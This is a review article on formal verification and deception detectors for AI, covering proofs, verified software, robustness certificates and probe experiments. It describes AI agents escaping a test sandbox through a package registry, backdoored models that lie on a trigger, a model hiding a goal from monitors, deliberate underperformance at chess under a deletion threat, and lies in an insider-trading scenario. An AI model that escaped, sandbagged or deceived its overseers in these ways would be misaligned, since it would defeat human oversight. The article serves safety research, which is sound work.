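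The July break-in shows how a model of an environment can leave something out. The agents could download software from a package registry, and the tests accounted only for that use. But the agents could also make the real registry send requests to other servers. They would still have escaped even if there had been a valid proof that nothing could escape from the modelled environment.

### Complex answers and finite rulebooks

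Two other preprints make broader claims about what verification can't do. In *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, Hasan (2026) considers a record x of an AI's input, its output and the policy the output should follow. The Kolmogorov complexity of x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that prints x. A million zeros have low complexity, while a record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has high complexity.

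Hasan's theorem is that any fixed sound theory whose proofs a machine can list can't prove a statement of the form "x follows the policy and K(x) is greater than n" once n is large enough. Here K(x) is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x. Suppose the theory could prove such a statement for n equal to a billion. A short program could then search through the proofs for the first such statement and print the x in it. That program would be far shorter than a billion bits, so K(x) would be less than a billion, which contradicts the statement.

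Hasan also assumes that, for infinitely many lengths, at least a fixed share of all possible records follow the policy. Many of those records must then be complex, and he concludes that no fixed verifier can certify all of them. This doesn't follow, because a verifier that can't prove a record is both complex and compliant may still be able to prove that it is compliant. Suppose the policy is that an answer, written in binary, must begin with a 0. Half of all possible answers follow it, most of them are highly complex, and a verifier can certify any of them by reading one digit.

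As a remedy, Hasan proposes attaching a proof to each output. If his conclusion were right, this would fail too, because the fixed program that checks the proofs is itself a verifier. So for a real neural network, the theorem limits our ability to prove that its answers are complex, but it doesn't show that any of its safe answers are impossible to certify.

The rulebook theorem supports firmer conclusions. Pérez-Acle imagines a gatekeeper who decides which of an AI assistant's programs may run. One rulebook lists the programs to allow and another lists those to refuse, and every entry needs evidence that a machine can check in finite time. If the rule is "never open the safe", the list of programs to refuse can be complete, because every violation eventually shows up in a run, but the list of programs to allow can't be, because a complete one would let us solve the halting problem, which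 is impossible.

If both lists must be correct, any list of permissions also misses a safe program not much longer than the list. The program searches for evidence that the list certifies it, and opens the safe if it finds any. A correct list can't contain that evidence, because the program would find it and open the safe. So the program never opens the safe, and is therefore safe even though the list doesn't certify it.

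For some rules, neither list can be complete. One such rule is that a program must publish the same output whichever of two secrets it receives. If the secret is whether the program is being tested, the rule becomes "behave the same in tests as in use", which a schemer would break. If a program publishes a warning in the test but has so far published nothing in use, it may be withholding the warning or it may just be slow.

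The theorem assumes that programs can express any computation, with no limit on time or memory, and that the rules concern only visible behaviour. A network with fixed weights and a limit on the length of its answers doesn't meet the first assumption, so the theorem doesn't rule out an exact check of that network. It applies more directly to the programs that a network writes.

A gatekeeper can still approve only the kinds of programs it can recognise as safe and refuse the rest, including some harmless ones. Linux does this with programs that extend its core. Rules are also easier to check when they require a visible act, such as filing a plan before starting work, because nothing the program does later can undo that act.

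### Writing "does not deceive" as a formula

Opening a safe is a visible event, but the words of a lie may be the same as the words of an honest mistake. To prove that a system doesn't deceive, somebody first has to write down the difference. Call the AI S, its listener T, and the statement in question φ. The simplest rule mentions only the statement:

If S says φ, then φ is true.

This forbids honest mistakes, such as a careful weather forecast that turns out wrong. It also allows answers that are true but misleading, such as "I had one" from a boy who has eaten six biscuits.

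A better rule refers to what the AI believes:

If S says φ, then S believes φ.

The forecaster does not break this rule, but neither does the boy, who believes that he had one. The rule also forbids an AI from writing dialogue for a villain. FIPA-ACL, a standard for messages between software agents, similarly requires a program to believe whatever it asserts. But as *Formalizing the Moral Evaluation of Speech Acts* (2026) points out, nobody can verify this from outside, because a program's beliefs are part of its private state.

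A definition of deception also has to specify how probable an AI must consider a claim to count as believing it. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) defines an honest answer as the one that the AI considers most probable. Suppose an AI thinks there is a 51% chance that the ice on a lake will bear a skater. By this definition, it can honestly say that the ice will hold, even though it thinks there is a 49% chance that the skater will fall through.

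Neither rule covers silence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) notes that nobody can lie by omission, since lying requires a statement. People can still deceive by omission, so the formula has to mention the listener:

S never causes T to believe something false.

Some researchers define deception largely by this kind of effect. *AI Deception* (2025) counts a signal as deceptive if it leads the receiver to false beliefs and to actions that benefit the AI system, whether or not the system intended this. An innocent misunderstanding can meet that definition. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) argues that effects alone don't show why a model misled someone. If a fraudster tells a model to write a scam email, the deceptive aim is the fraudster's, unless the model itself chose to mislead because of the expected effect.

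The effect also depends on the model of the listener. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) uses a listener who assumes that whatever the speaker mentions is probably true and learns nothing from what the speaker leaves out. If a seller doesn't mention that a house is damp, this listener's opinion about damp doesn't change, but a real buyer might take the silence as a sign that the house is dry.

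### Adding intention

Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, use a formula that includes intention and both parties' beliefs. S deceives T about φ if all of these hold:

- S intentionally causes T's decision.
- T believes φ, and φ is false.
- S doesn't believe φ.

The formula defines belief and intention by behaviour. An agent believes φ if it acts as though it had observed φ to be true, and would have acted differently had it observed φ to be false. It intends an outcome if it would have been content to act differently had that outcome been guaranteed anyway. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) explains that this excludes misleading someone by accident.

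Sahbane and colleagues try the formula on a small game. An army is strong with probability 0.9 and otherwise weak. Its enemy sees only whether it defends or retreats, and wants to attack only a weak army. The army gets 2 points if the enemy doesn't attack, plus 1 point if it defends when strong or retreats when weak. In equilibrium the army always defends, and the enemy attacks only if it sees a retreat.

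When the army is weak, it deceives the enemy by defending. The enemy falsely believes that the army is strong, because it holds back as it would if it had seen a strong army, and it would have attacked if it had seen a weak one. The army doesn't believe this, because it defends whether it is strong or weak. A weak army defends in order to prevent an attack, because if the enemy were certain not to attack, it would retreat and get 3 points instead of 2.

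Sahbane and colleagues wrote a program that checks all three conditions in every possible situation, which amounts to a proof for the whole game. This game has two situations, and their other game has six. They warn that the method may become intractable for realistic problems.

They also tried to prevent deception by training the speaker as if it couldn't influence the listener. This worked in the army game, but in the other game the speaker could earn points only by influencing the listener, so it learned nothing useful. A system that never influences anyone meets the specification but would not be useful as a research assistant.

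The formula still puts some cases on the wrong side. It counts a bluff in poker as deception, although the players have agreed to a game with bluffing. And it lets several harmful cases through:

- An AI hides a test result so that a patient stays undecided about an operation. The patient has no false belief. Philosophers disagree, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, about whether preventing a true belief is enough for deception.
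- An AI gives a false report to an inspector who would have signed the form anyway. It can't intentionally cause a decision that it can't influence.
- A salesman, human or artificial, has persuaded himself that a faulty product is sound because believing it helps him sell. He passes because he believes what he says.

Requiring the AI to tell T everything it knows that would change T's decision would address omissions, but it would also make the AI give a patient's diagnosis to his insurer. The AI could also comply while burying the one important fact on page 400 of a report. A rule against that would need another term for what T is likely to read and understand.

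### Finding the AI's beliefs

Even with a perfect formula, researchers would need a way to find out what a given network believes. The army's beliefs are easy to work out because the rules of the game determine what it would do in each situation. With a language model, researchers have to change what the model has observed and see how its behaviour changes. Smith and Chughtai point out that a new prompt may change the model's belief, or may only lead it to play a role in which it talks as if it believed something else, and it is hard to tell which has happened.

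Developers might try to avoid this by training the AI to report its beliefs. Friedl and colleagues, in another preprint, prove that feedback on the AI's answers can't guarantee that this training works. Suppose an engineer labels pieces of code as correct or faulty, and every label is right. An AI trained on these labels may learn either to report whether the code is correct or to predict what the engineer would say. Both strategies give the same answers throughout training and differ only when the code contains a fault the engineer would miss.

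The theorem assumes that the evaluator would make mistakes on some cases outside the training data, and that the training method doesn't favour one equally successful AI over another. It shows that training may produce the imitator, but not that this is likely. If the engineer also makes mistakes during training, in a pattern that the AI can learn, the imitator is certain to score best. The theorem doesn't cover methods that use the AI's internal computations to choose between the two, but developers using such methods would need evidence that they had read those computations correctly.

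A proof of honesty would depend on experiments. The proof could show that a certain pattern of numbers in the network never occurs together with a certain kind of answer. But no theorem can settle whether that pattern is a belief, because that depends on how faithfully the proof's mathematical model represents the real system.

Developers could instead prove something narrower that doesn't mention beliefs, such as that a model gives the same answers when they change the one sentence that tells it whether it is being tested. This requirement would have ruled out Santos-Grueiro's "REFUSE" and "COMPLY" model. But a model that lies in both settings would meet it, and a harmless model would fail it by correctly answering the question "Is this a test?"

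## What formal verification has achieved in practice

Formal verification has a long record in ordinary software, where people can often say exactly what a program should do. Researchers have spent months or years trying to break programs with machine-checked proofs. They found bugs, but hardly ever in the parts that the proof covered.

### A proved compiler against ten others

A compiler turns the code programmers write into instructions for a processor, and a faulty one can put a mistake into a correct program without warning. CompCert, a compiler for the programming language C, has a proof that its central stages never do this. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, tested it along with ten ordinary compilers.

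Csmith is a tool that generates random C programs, each of which ends by printing a number calculated from its variables. Researchers compiled each program with several compilers and compared the numbers it printed. If the program printed 7 when compiled with two of the compilers and 9 with a third, the third compiler was probably at fault. Csmith had to avoid the 191 situations in which the C standard lets a program do anything, because the program could then print different numbers even if every compiler was correct.

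Comparing the outputs of several programs can reveal errors without an answer key, which makes this kind of test attractive for deception detectors. Yang and colleagues never saw two unrelated compilers give the same wrong answer, and they thought this was because compilers differ so much internally. Deception detectors, however, may share blind spots that lead them to make the same mistake.

In three years the team reported more than 325 bugs. All eleven compilers crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others. CompCert's bugs, however, were in unusual places. Six of its mistranslations came from the front end, the part that reads the source code, which the proof didn't cover. One of these produced the wrong result when a program checked whether −1 was less than or equal to a number that could only be 0 or 1. Two other bugs arose because the proof's description of a processor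 left out the maximum size of a number in an instruction. CompCert could therefore write an instruction with a number too large to fit, although the next program in the chain rejected it.

In the middle stages of compilation, which rearrange a program to make it faster, Csmith found bugs in every other compiler tested but none in CompCert. CompCert's main developer extended the proof to some of the code in other stages where bugs had been found. By early 2011, after about six years of processor time, Csmith could no longer find a mistranslation in the development version. This is strong evidence that CompCert translates correctly, but only for the kind of program that Csmith generates, which has no text strings, no floating-point numbers and no functions that call themselves.

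### Sixteen bugs at the edges

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three research programs, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, that keep copies of the same data on several computers. The copies have to stay consistent even when messages arrive late or a computer crashes, which is notoriously hard to program correctly.

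The team read the code, duplicated and dropped network messages, and made disk operations fail. They found 16 bugs, but none in the protocols (the rules by which the computers coordinate), despite looking for more than eight months. Protocol bugs are common in unverified systems.

| Where the bugs were | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code connecting the proved part to the network and disk | 11 | Verdi erased its old backup before it had safely written the new one, so a crash in between lost data |
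| Verification tools | 3 | Under some conditions, IronFleet's tools accepted incorrect programs |
| Specification | 2 | A check in one of Chapar's example programs tested something that was always true |

The other specification bug involved duplicate requests. Networks sometimes deliver a request twice, which could make a bank move £100 when a customer asked it to move £50. IronFleet ignored duplicates, but when the researchers changed seven lines of code to switch this off, the program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they knew about this and hadn't meant the specification to cover duplicates. The two groups of experts had expected different things from the same specification.

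Proofs often leave out memory as well. In Verdi, a function that a tool had generated from proved code used up its available memory and crashed the program when another computer fell more than 500,000 requests behind.

A formally verified deception detector would probably fail in similar places. The proof might cover the calculation that classifies an AI's internal activity as deceptive or honest, but not the program that copies the activity to the detector. That program might cut off the activity from the end of a long answer. But people would know where to look for such bugs. The parts where Fonseca and colleagues found bugs were usually a few hundred lines of code, and their test kit automatically detects 13 of the 16 bugs.

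### What a robustness certificate covers

A compiler has a specification because people designed the programming language, but a neural network that recognises buses has none, since nobody can write down which arrangements of pixels show a bus. Researchers usually prove a more modest property, local robustness, which means that small changes to one particular picture don't change its label. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) defines a network as locally robust at a picture x₀ with correct label c if it gives the label c to every x with ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε.

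A 32 by 32 pixel colour picture of a bus consists of 3,072 numbers, usually on a scale from 0 to 255. If ε lets each number move up or down by one step, the certificate covers more than 10^1465 pictures, too many to test individually, but it doesn't cover a photograph of the same bus from behind.

To produce a certificate, a verifier works out the highest and lowest values that each part of the network can reach. Vorobyov and Ilyushin give a small example:

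1. Two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each lie between −1 and 1.
2. The network calculates y₁ = x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = x₁ − x₂, which each lie between −2 and 2.
3. It then calculates z = y₁ + y₂. Judging by the two ranges alone, z could be anywhere from −4 to 4.
4. But z is just 2x₁, so it really lies between −2 and 2.

The ranges from step 2 aren't enough to prove that z never exceeds 3, although the claim is true. This rough method never certifies a false claim, but it often gives no answer. Better methods keep track of how each value depends on the inputs and split hard cases into smaller ones until they reach an answer or run out of time. For a common type of network, the problem is NP-complete, so the time every known exact method takes grows exponentially with network size in the worst case.

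The error from the rough method also builds up from layer to layer. To save memory, Vorobyov and Ilyushin divided the calculation between two graphics processors and used the rough method for some of the steps. The limits hardly changed in a two-layer network, but in a six-layer network they were off by more than 700. Another way of dividing the work gave exactly the same limits as a single processor but saved less memory.

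### The largest networks in the 2026 competition

Every year, researchers compare their verifiers on a shared set of problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 tools. The table gives some results for the overall winner, α,β-CROWN. A network's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts.

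| Network | Parameters | Claims proved | Claims refuted | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGGNet-16, which labels photographs | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Two vision transformers, which label small pictures | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Collision avoidance for aircraft | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| A sentence classifier | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| A controller for a small drone | 275 | 68 | 12 | 0 |

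The claims about VGGNet-16 covered changes ranging from a single altered pixel to small alterations across the whole picture. VGGNet-16 was the largest network in the competition, but today's language models are transformers, and the competition's transformers were about 1,800 times smaller than VGGNet-16. Their designers had made them shallow and narrow to make them easier to verify, and these transformers labelled only about 60% of ordinary pictures correctly.

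Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 claims about the transformers. That may be a real advance, but the benchmark's designers had removed the pictures for which they could find a counterexample, so the organisers would have had little chance of catching a tool that answered "proved" every time. On other problems, the organisers counted ten of ACT's answers as wrong.

Most of these verifiers had bugs themselves. Eight of the 13 gave at least one answer in the main part of the competition that was wrong or lacked a required counterexample. The winner gave one such answer, and an unfinished newcomer gave 955. Errors are much easier to catch when a tool reports that a claim is false, because it has to supply an input that breaks the claim, and the organisers run the network on that input. When a tool reports that a claim is true, the organisers usually have nothing to compare the result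 with except the other tools' answers. They hope eventually to make the tools produce proofs that a separate program can check.

The runner-up, Vibecheck, gave no wrong answers. Its makers call it "vibe-coded", which usually means an AI wrote most of the code from instructions in plain English. If an AI did write most of Vibecheck, AI systems can already do useful work on verification, at least where a competition can expose their mistakes.

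Researchers can certify larger networks if they accept a weaker kind of certificate. In randomised smoothing, they add random noise to a picture many times and take the label that the network gives most often. If that label wins by a wide enough margin, no small change to the picture can overturn the vote. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) applies the method to BEiT large, a classifier that labels 88.6% of its validation pictures correctly, and uses a second network to remove noise before classification. According to *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025), such a network can misjudge the noise, which makes the final labels worse. The certificate applies to the vote, not the original classifier, and holds only with high probability because researchers estimate the vote from a sample.

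Of the networks in the table, the sentence classifier is the closest to a deception detector, and the winner refuted more claims about it than it proved. Even the proved claims cover only small changes to the 30 numbers that represent a sentence. Rewording a sentence without changing its meaning may change those numbers by more than the certificate allows. A robustness certificate for a deception detector would have the same limits. It could show that a slight disturbance won't change the detector's verdict from deceptive to honest, but not that the original verdict was correct.

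### Shorter proofs from understanding the network

Verifiers like these treat a network as a long calculation and don't require an explanation of how it solves its task. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) asked whether such an explanation would make proofs shorter. (Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out from a network's internal numbers what procedure it has learned.) They took 151 very small transformers that had learned to pick the largest number from a short list and proved lower limits on how often each was right.

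The most obvious proof is to run the model on every possible list. A computer can check all of the roughly 17 million lists of four numbers from 0 to 63, but with twenty numbers there are about 10^36 lists, which is too many to check. A shorter proof starts from an explanation of how the model works, for example that it attends mainly to the largest number and copies it to the output. The proof then has to establish a bound on how much the rest of the network could interfere.

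A shorter proof usually guarantees a lower minimum accuracy for the model. Gross and colleagues found that this minimum fell less when the explanation matched the network closely. So researchers can also test whether they have understood a model by checking how high an accuracy a short proof can guarantee. Such a test would be useful to anyone who claims to have found the part of a network that represents lying.

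The main obstacle was a large number of small errors with no pattern to them. A proof has to assume the worst case for each one, so if there are 100 errors of at most 1 each, it must allow for a total of 100, even if they nearly always cancel out. This is a serious problem for large models, which have far more room for such errors. The task of picking the largest number also has an exact right answer, so it was clear what had to be proved.

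### Estimates between proof and sampling

The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, has proposed a way to avoid the worst-case assumption. *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) starts from how mathematicians reason when they can't find a proof: they treat quantities as unrelated until they have a reason to think otherwise. If the 100 errors are independent and each is equally likely to be +1 or −1, their total will usually be about 10 above or below zero. The group calls this reasoning a heuristic argument. It can be wrong, and people revise the estimate when they discover that some of the errors are connected.

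A heuristic argument might help with behaviour that is too rare to show up in tests. For example, a model might lie only when two unusual conditions occur together, each of them on one input in 10,000. If the conditions are independent, a tester would need about 100 million random inputs to see one lie. A researcher who could find both conditions inside the network could instead estimate how often the model lies by multiplying their probabilities. But if the conditions tend to occur together, that estimate could be thousands of times too low.

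Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outcomes in Language Models*, tested related methods for estimating how often a small language model would produce a particular output too rare to find by random sampling. Extrapolating from the model's internal values worked better than random sampling, but searching for inputs that led to the output worked better still. This suggests that, with these methods, searching for inputs that make a model lie would be more useful for finding rare lies than estimating how often they occur.

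### Guaranteed safe AI

The proofs about the drone controller in the competition concern its stability, which means roughly that it brings the drone back under control after a disturbance. To describe how a drone moves, the researchers used a small neural network that they had trained to imitate a drone's motion. The 68 proofs are therefore about this imitation, and whether they apply to a real drone depends on how accurate it is.

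*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), proposes the same kind of proof for much more capable systems. It has three parts:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier provides a proof, which people can audit, that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right.

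For an AI that runs a greenhouse, the world model might describe how the heater and the vents change the temperature, and the specification might be that the temperature stays between 5 and 35 degrees. The AI would have to supply a proof that each plan meets the specification. The gardener wouldn't need to know whether the AI was honest, because the verifier would reject any plan that violated the specification.

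Andrew Dickson objected in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that a proof applies to a mathematical model and never directly to the physical world. He argued that the dangers people worry about most, such as an engineered virus, involve systems too complicated to model accurately. Even a good model would require measurements of the starting conditions that people can't realistically collect.

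One reply is that a world model can be cautious instead of accurate. For example, a model of a greenhouse can allow for any outdoor temperature from −20 to 45 degrees, and a plan that is safe at all of those temperatures doesn't depend on a weather forecast. This works well for greenhouses but much less well for biology, where a model that allowed for everything scientists don't know about a new molecule would let them prove very little about it. The AI would then have to do nothing or act without a proof.

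Deception is also difficult to model, because it depends on what the listener will believe. A cautious model would allow for every way the listener might misunderstand, so almost no answer would pass.

Dickson's objection is weaker when everything that matters happens inside a computer, although the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face began with agents escaping through a connection that their testers had not fully accounted for. Security specialists see some promise in proofs about computer systems. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., 2026) drew on more than 20 leaders and experts, who ranked formal verification of security properties ninth in importance. The aim of such verification was to rule out specific dangerous actions, such as an AI sending data out without permission. This falls far short of proving an AI safe in general, but a deceptive AI can do less harm if it can't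 send anything out.

### Proofs written by AI

Writing a proof about a large program used to take experts years. Early in 2026, ten AI agents rewrote zlib, a widely used file compression program, and proved that the new version worked. They used Lean, which is both a programming language and a proof checker. Lean's chief architect, Leo de Moura (2026), in *Lean*, presented this as a proof "for every possible input". One of the main theorems is slightly narrower: compressing and then decompressing data returns the original if the data is smaller than one gigabyte.

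The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how a programmer then set another AI agent to attack the program, after removing the theorems and documentation because the agent might give up if it learned that the code was proved. In about 19 hours, the agent ran more than 105 million tests and found no memory faults in the program's own code. But a 156-byte file could crash the program if its stated size was several exabytes, because the agents that wrote the program had proved nothing about the part that reads the stated size.

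The other bug was in the supporting code that every Lean program relies on. When a program tried to allocate an enormous amount of memory, the size calculation overflowed and the program got only about 23 bytes, which incoming data could then overrun. Both bugs were outside the proof, as were most of the bugs found in CompCert fifteen years earlier.

The compression theorem also requires less than it seems to. A compressor and decompressor that both left every file unchanged would satisfy it. The agents' program does compress files, but people have to learn that from other theorems or by running it.

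As long as the checker is sound, people can rely on a machine-checked proof without trusting the AI that wrote it. This applies to the mathematical manuscripts from October 2026 that OpenAI checked with Lean. A reader has to understand the theorem and its definitions, which might fill a page, but doesn't have to follow the proof, which might be thousands of pages long. A mathematician still has to follow the argument in the manuscripts without a Lean proof.

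The page that people do read is important because Lean doesn't check whether definitions match their intended meaning. For example, an AI might claim to have proved Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, using a definition of "prime" that accidentally includes all odd numbers. Lean would accept the proof, since every even number is 1 plus an odd number. A mathematician who read the definition would notice the error at once, because mathematicians agreed long ago on what a prime is.

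There is no such agreement about deception, so someone reading a theorem about a deception detector couldn't spot a bad definition so easily.

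## Experiments on deception detectors

Researchers usually build deception detectors from examples rather than from a definition of deception. They collect answers they consider deceptive and answers they consider honest, then use a computer to look for a pattern in the model's internal activity that separates the two. These detectors do very well on new examples of the kinds of lie they were trained on, but often much worse on other kinds.

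### Building a probe

Each time a language model reads a token, every layer of the network produces a list of numbers, often several thousand of them, called activations. A probe turns one of these lists into a score. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, built a probe for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a fairly small model, roughly like this:

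1. They had other AI systems write about 65,000 conversations, each with a truthful and a deceptive answer to the same question. In one, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened. The deceptive answer is no.
2. They set aside 5% of the conversations, ran the model on the answers, and recorded the middle layer's activations at the end of each answer.
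3. They fitted a logistic regression. It gives each activation a weight, adds up the weighted activations, and converts the total t into a score between 0 and 1 with the formula 1/(1 + e^−t). The computer looks for weights that give deceptive answers high scores and honest answers low ones.
4. They chose a threshold. The detector flags any new answer that scores above it.

Suppose there are only two activations, with weights 2 and −1, and a constant of −1 is added to the weighted sum. An answer with activations 1.5 and 0.5 has a total of 1.5 and a score of 0.82. An answer with activations 0.5 and 1 has a total of −1 and a score of 0.27. A threshold of 0.5 flags the first answer and passes the second.

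Lowering a detector's threshold catches more lies but also flags more honest answers. Cundy and Gleave's probe caught about 35% of the lies when they allowed almost no false alarms, about 91% at a false-alarm rate of 1%, and 99.8% at a rate of 25%. They also found the probe relied partly on how an answer was phrased, so careful wording could make it give the wrong result.

### Why most alarms may be false

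Suppose one in 1,000 of an AI's answers is deceptive, and a detector catches 95% of deceptive answers and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. Out of 100,000 answers, 100 are deceptive, and the detector flags 95 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 honest answers, so about 9% of its 1,094 flags are correct.

Catching every lie would hardly change this figure, because there would still be 999 false alarms. But if the false-alarm rate fell to 0.1%, about half of the alarms would be real. When deception is rare, how far people can trust an alarm depends mostly on the false-alarm rate.

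Even with the original detector, a reviewer could see 95% of the lies by reading about 1% of the answers. But she would still have to recognise them as lies. In conceptual research she often couldn't, which would leave her unable to tell which of a thousand alarms were real.

### From simple facts to insider trading

The rates in this example are close to what Apollo Research reported for its linear probes in 2025. According to Cundy and Gleave, those probes caught 95–99% of deceptive answers with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Their AUROC reached as high as 0.99, where 1 is perfect.

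Apollo trained its probes on very simple lies. The researchers instructed a model to be honest or deceptive and recorded its activations on short statements of fact. *Did you lie?* (2026), which uses a version of the same probe, cuts the last five words off each statement, so the probe reads the model's activations before the statement is complete.

The researchers then tested the probes in scenarios where nobody had told the model to lie. In one, the model plays a trading bot that receives an inside tip, which company policy forbids it to use. If it trades on the tip, its boss asks whether it had inside information.

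It's encouraging that probes trained on instructed lies about simple facts could detect an unprompted lie about a share trade. But 0.99 was the best result, not a typical one, and the model may have thought it was playing a role. Bilal Chughtai, who worked on the Apollo study, later raised the role-playing problem with the trading scenario.

### Lies of a different kind

Liars' Bench, which Kretschmar and colleagues released in 2025, tests detectors on more varied lies. According to *Telling FIBS* (2026), it contains lies and honest answers from four open-weight models (models that anyone can download) in seven settings. In one setting, the model has instructions to lie about whether a statement is true. In another, researchers trained the model to answer questions wrongly whenever the prompt began with a trigger, such as a man's first name or a formal greeting.

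Detectors that worked on one kind of lie often failed on another. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) notes that this happened particularly when the transcript alone didn't reveal the lie. Anyone who knows some geography can catch a model that says Paris is in Spain, but if the model lies about its own training, a reader may have nothing to check the answer against.

Such lies are the main reason to want a white-box detector. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, from FAR.AI, describes a model trained to use the word "incidentally" whenever it answered a question about physics, and to deny having this goal. When a black-box monitor questioned it, the model denied the goal convincingly unless the monitor gave it a password.

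One possible explanation for the failures was that detectors had learned from the wrong lies. People or other AI systems had often written the training examples, and a model may process somebody else's lie differently from its own. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, a study published by Anthropic, therefore collected lies that models had produced themselves. They put models from eight families in 12 settings and labelled about 200,000 examples. These are three of the situations:

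- The model plays a publicist and denies an embarrassing fact that it states correctly when asked neutrally.
- The model's instructions threaten to delete it if it plays chess too well. It picks a bad move and then stands by it.
- A star marks one answer in a quiz. The model has learned from earlier questions that starred answers are correct, so it picks that one, but it gives a different reason.

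The researchers looked for lies by asking the model a question neutrally and then again under pressure. If the answers conflicted, GPT-5 reviewed the record, including the correct answer, and judged whether the model had lied.

The detectors in this study were Gemma 3 models, not probes, trained to read a transcript and answer the question "Did you lie?" The researchers trained them on half of the kinds of lie and tested them on both halves. The AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds used in training but was only 0.70–0.75 on the others, barely better than asking a model with no special training.

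Most of the improvement came within the first 400 training examples, and adding more kinds of lie did not improve detection of the kinds left out. Whether a detector worked in a new setting seemed to depend on how similar that setting looked to the one it was trained on. A detector trained on models that falsely denied being able to handle pictures made of text characters also caught models that played chess badly on purpose. Detectors trained on other kinds of lie could hardly detect deliberate underperformance.

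Larger models did much better without any special training. When the researchers asked Qwen3-235B about its own answers, it reached an AUROC of 0.98–0.99. This high score may partly reflect agreement between two capable models about what looks like a lie, because GPT-5 had produced the labels by reading the same transcripts with some extra information. The researchers had checked GPT-5 against a human annotator on only five to ten examples of each kind, and the two agreed on 60% to 100% of them.

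### Whether probes carry over better

Probes, even though they read a model's internal activity directly, have shown a weakness similar to that of the Anthropic detectors. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) trained probes on one dataset of lies and tested them on another. The probes for Llama models still worked reasonably well on the second dataset, though with more false alarms. For Qwen models, a probe that caught 90% of the lies also flagged more than 30% of the honest answers. If one answer in 1,000 were deceptive, that probe would raise about 330 false alarms for every lie it caught.

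A researcher posting on LessWrong trained probes on three datasets, tested each probe on the other two, and got an even worse result.

| Detector | On the kind of data it learned from | On other data |
|---|---|---|
| Trained Gemma 3 models (Hopkins and colleagues) | AUROC 0.95 | AUROC 0.70–0.75 |
| Probes set to catch 90% of lies (Hollinsworth and colleagues) | Under 3% false alarms in models above 1 billion parameters | Over 30% false alarms in Qwen models |
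| Probes in five models (LessWrong post) | Average AUROC 0.88–0.91 | Average AUROC 0.47 |

Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5. In 11 of the 30 tests on other data in the LessWrong post, the probe's AUROC was below 0.5, meaning it tended to give honest answers higher scores than deceptive ones.

Not everyone has found such a sharp drop. *Rift* (2026) reports that a probe trained on Qwen models also detected deception in two other model families, and that the pattern was the same in different languages. The prompts that led to lies were longer than the honest ones, so the researchers added filler words to the honest prompts until the lengths matched, in case the probe was only detecting length. This is some evidence that models represent lying in a common way. But a translated lie is still the same kind of lie, so the result across languages doesn't show that a probe would work on deceptions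 as different as denying a crime and deliberately playing a bad chess move.

Even a pattern that reliably accompanies deception may not cause it. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) compared lies that models were instructed to tell with lies they told unprompted, and found that being able to detect deception did not always mean being able to control it. Other researchers break activations down into smaller patterns, called features, and label each one with what it seems to represent. In *The Secret Agenda* (2025), using features labelled as deception failed to prevent clear cases of strategic lying, although the study found some useful patterns in an insider-trading scenario.

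For one of the probes in *Did you lie?*, the researchers instruct a model to answer honestly, to lie and then confess, or to lie and then deny it. They then ask it "did you lie in the last message?" and record its activations as it answers yes or no. The idea is that a lie may be easier to detect when the model has just had to think about it.

### What the answer key leaves out

All these scores depend on the lies being labelled correctly. Hopkins and colleagues changed about a quarter of their labels after checking them with GPT-5. In one setting, where a model judged its own earlier messages, they changed 46%.

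Smith, Chughtai and Neel Nanda think the problem is more fundamental than careless labelling. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* argues that researchers don't yet have examples of strategic deception that they can label with confidence. To label one, a researcher has to know what the model believed and whether it was trying to make somebody believe something else.

Even with animals, it is hard to tell whether deception is intentional. A stick insect fools birds, but it can't do otherwise. A dog may whine at the door as if it needed the toilet, then run out and play. It might be trying to mislead its owner, or it might just have learned that whining opens the door. The owner could find out more by acting sceptical to see whether the dog changes its approach. A poker player who bluffs is clearly thinking about what her opponent will believe.

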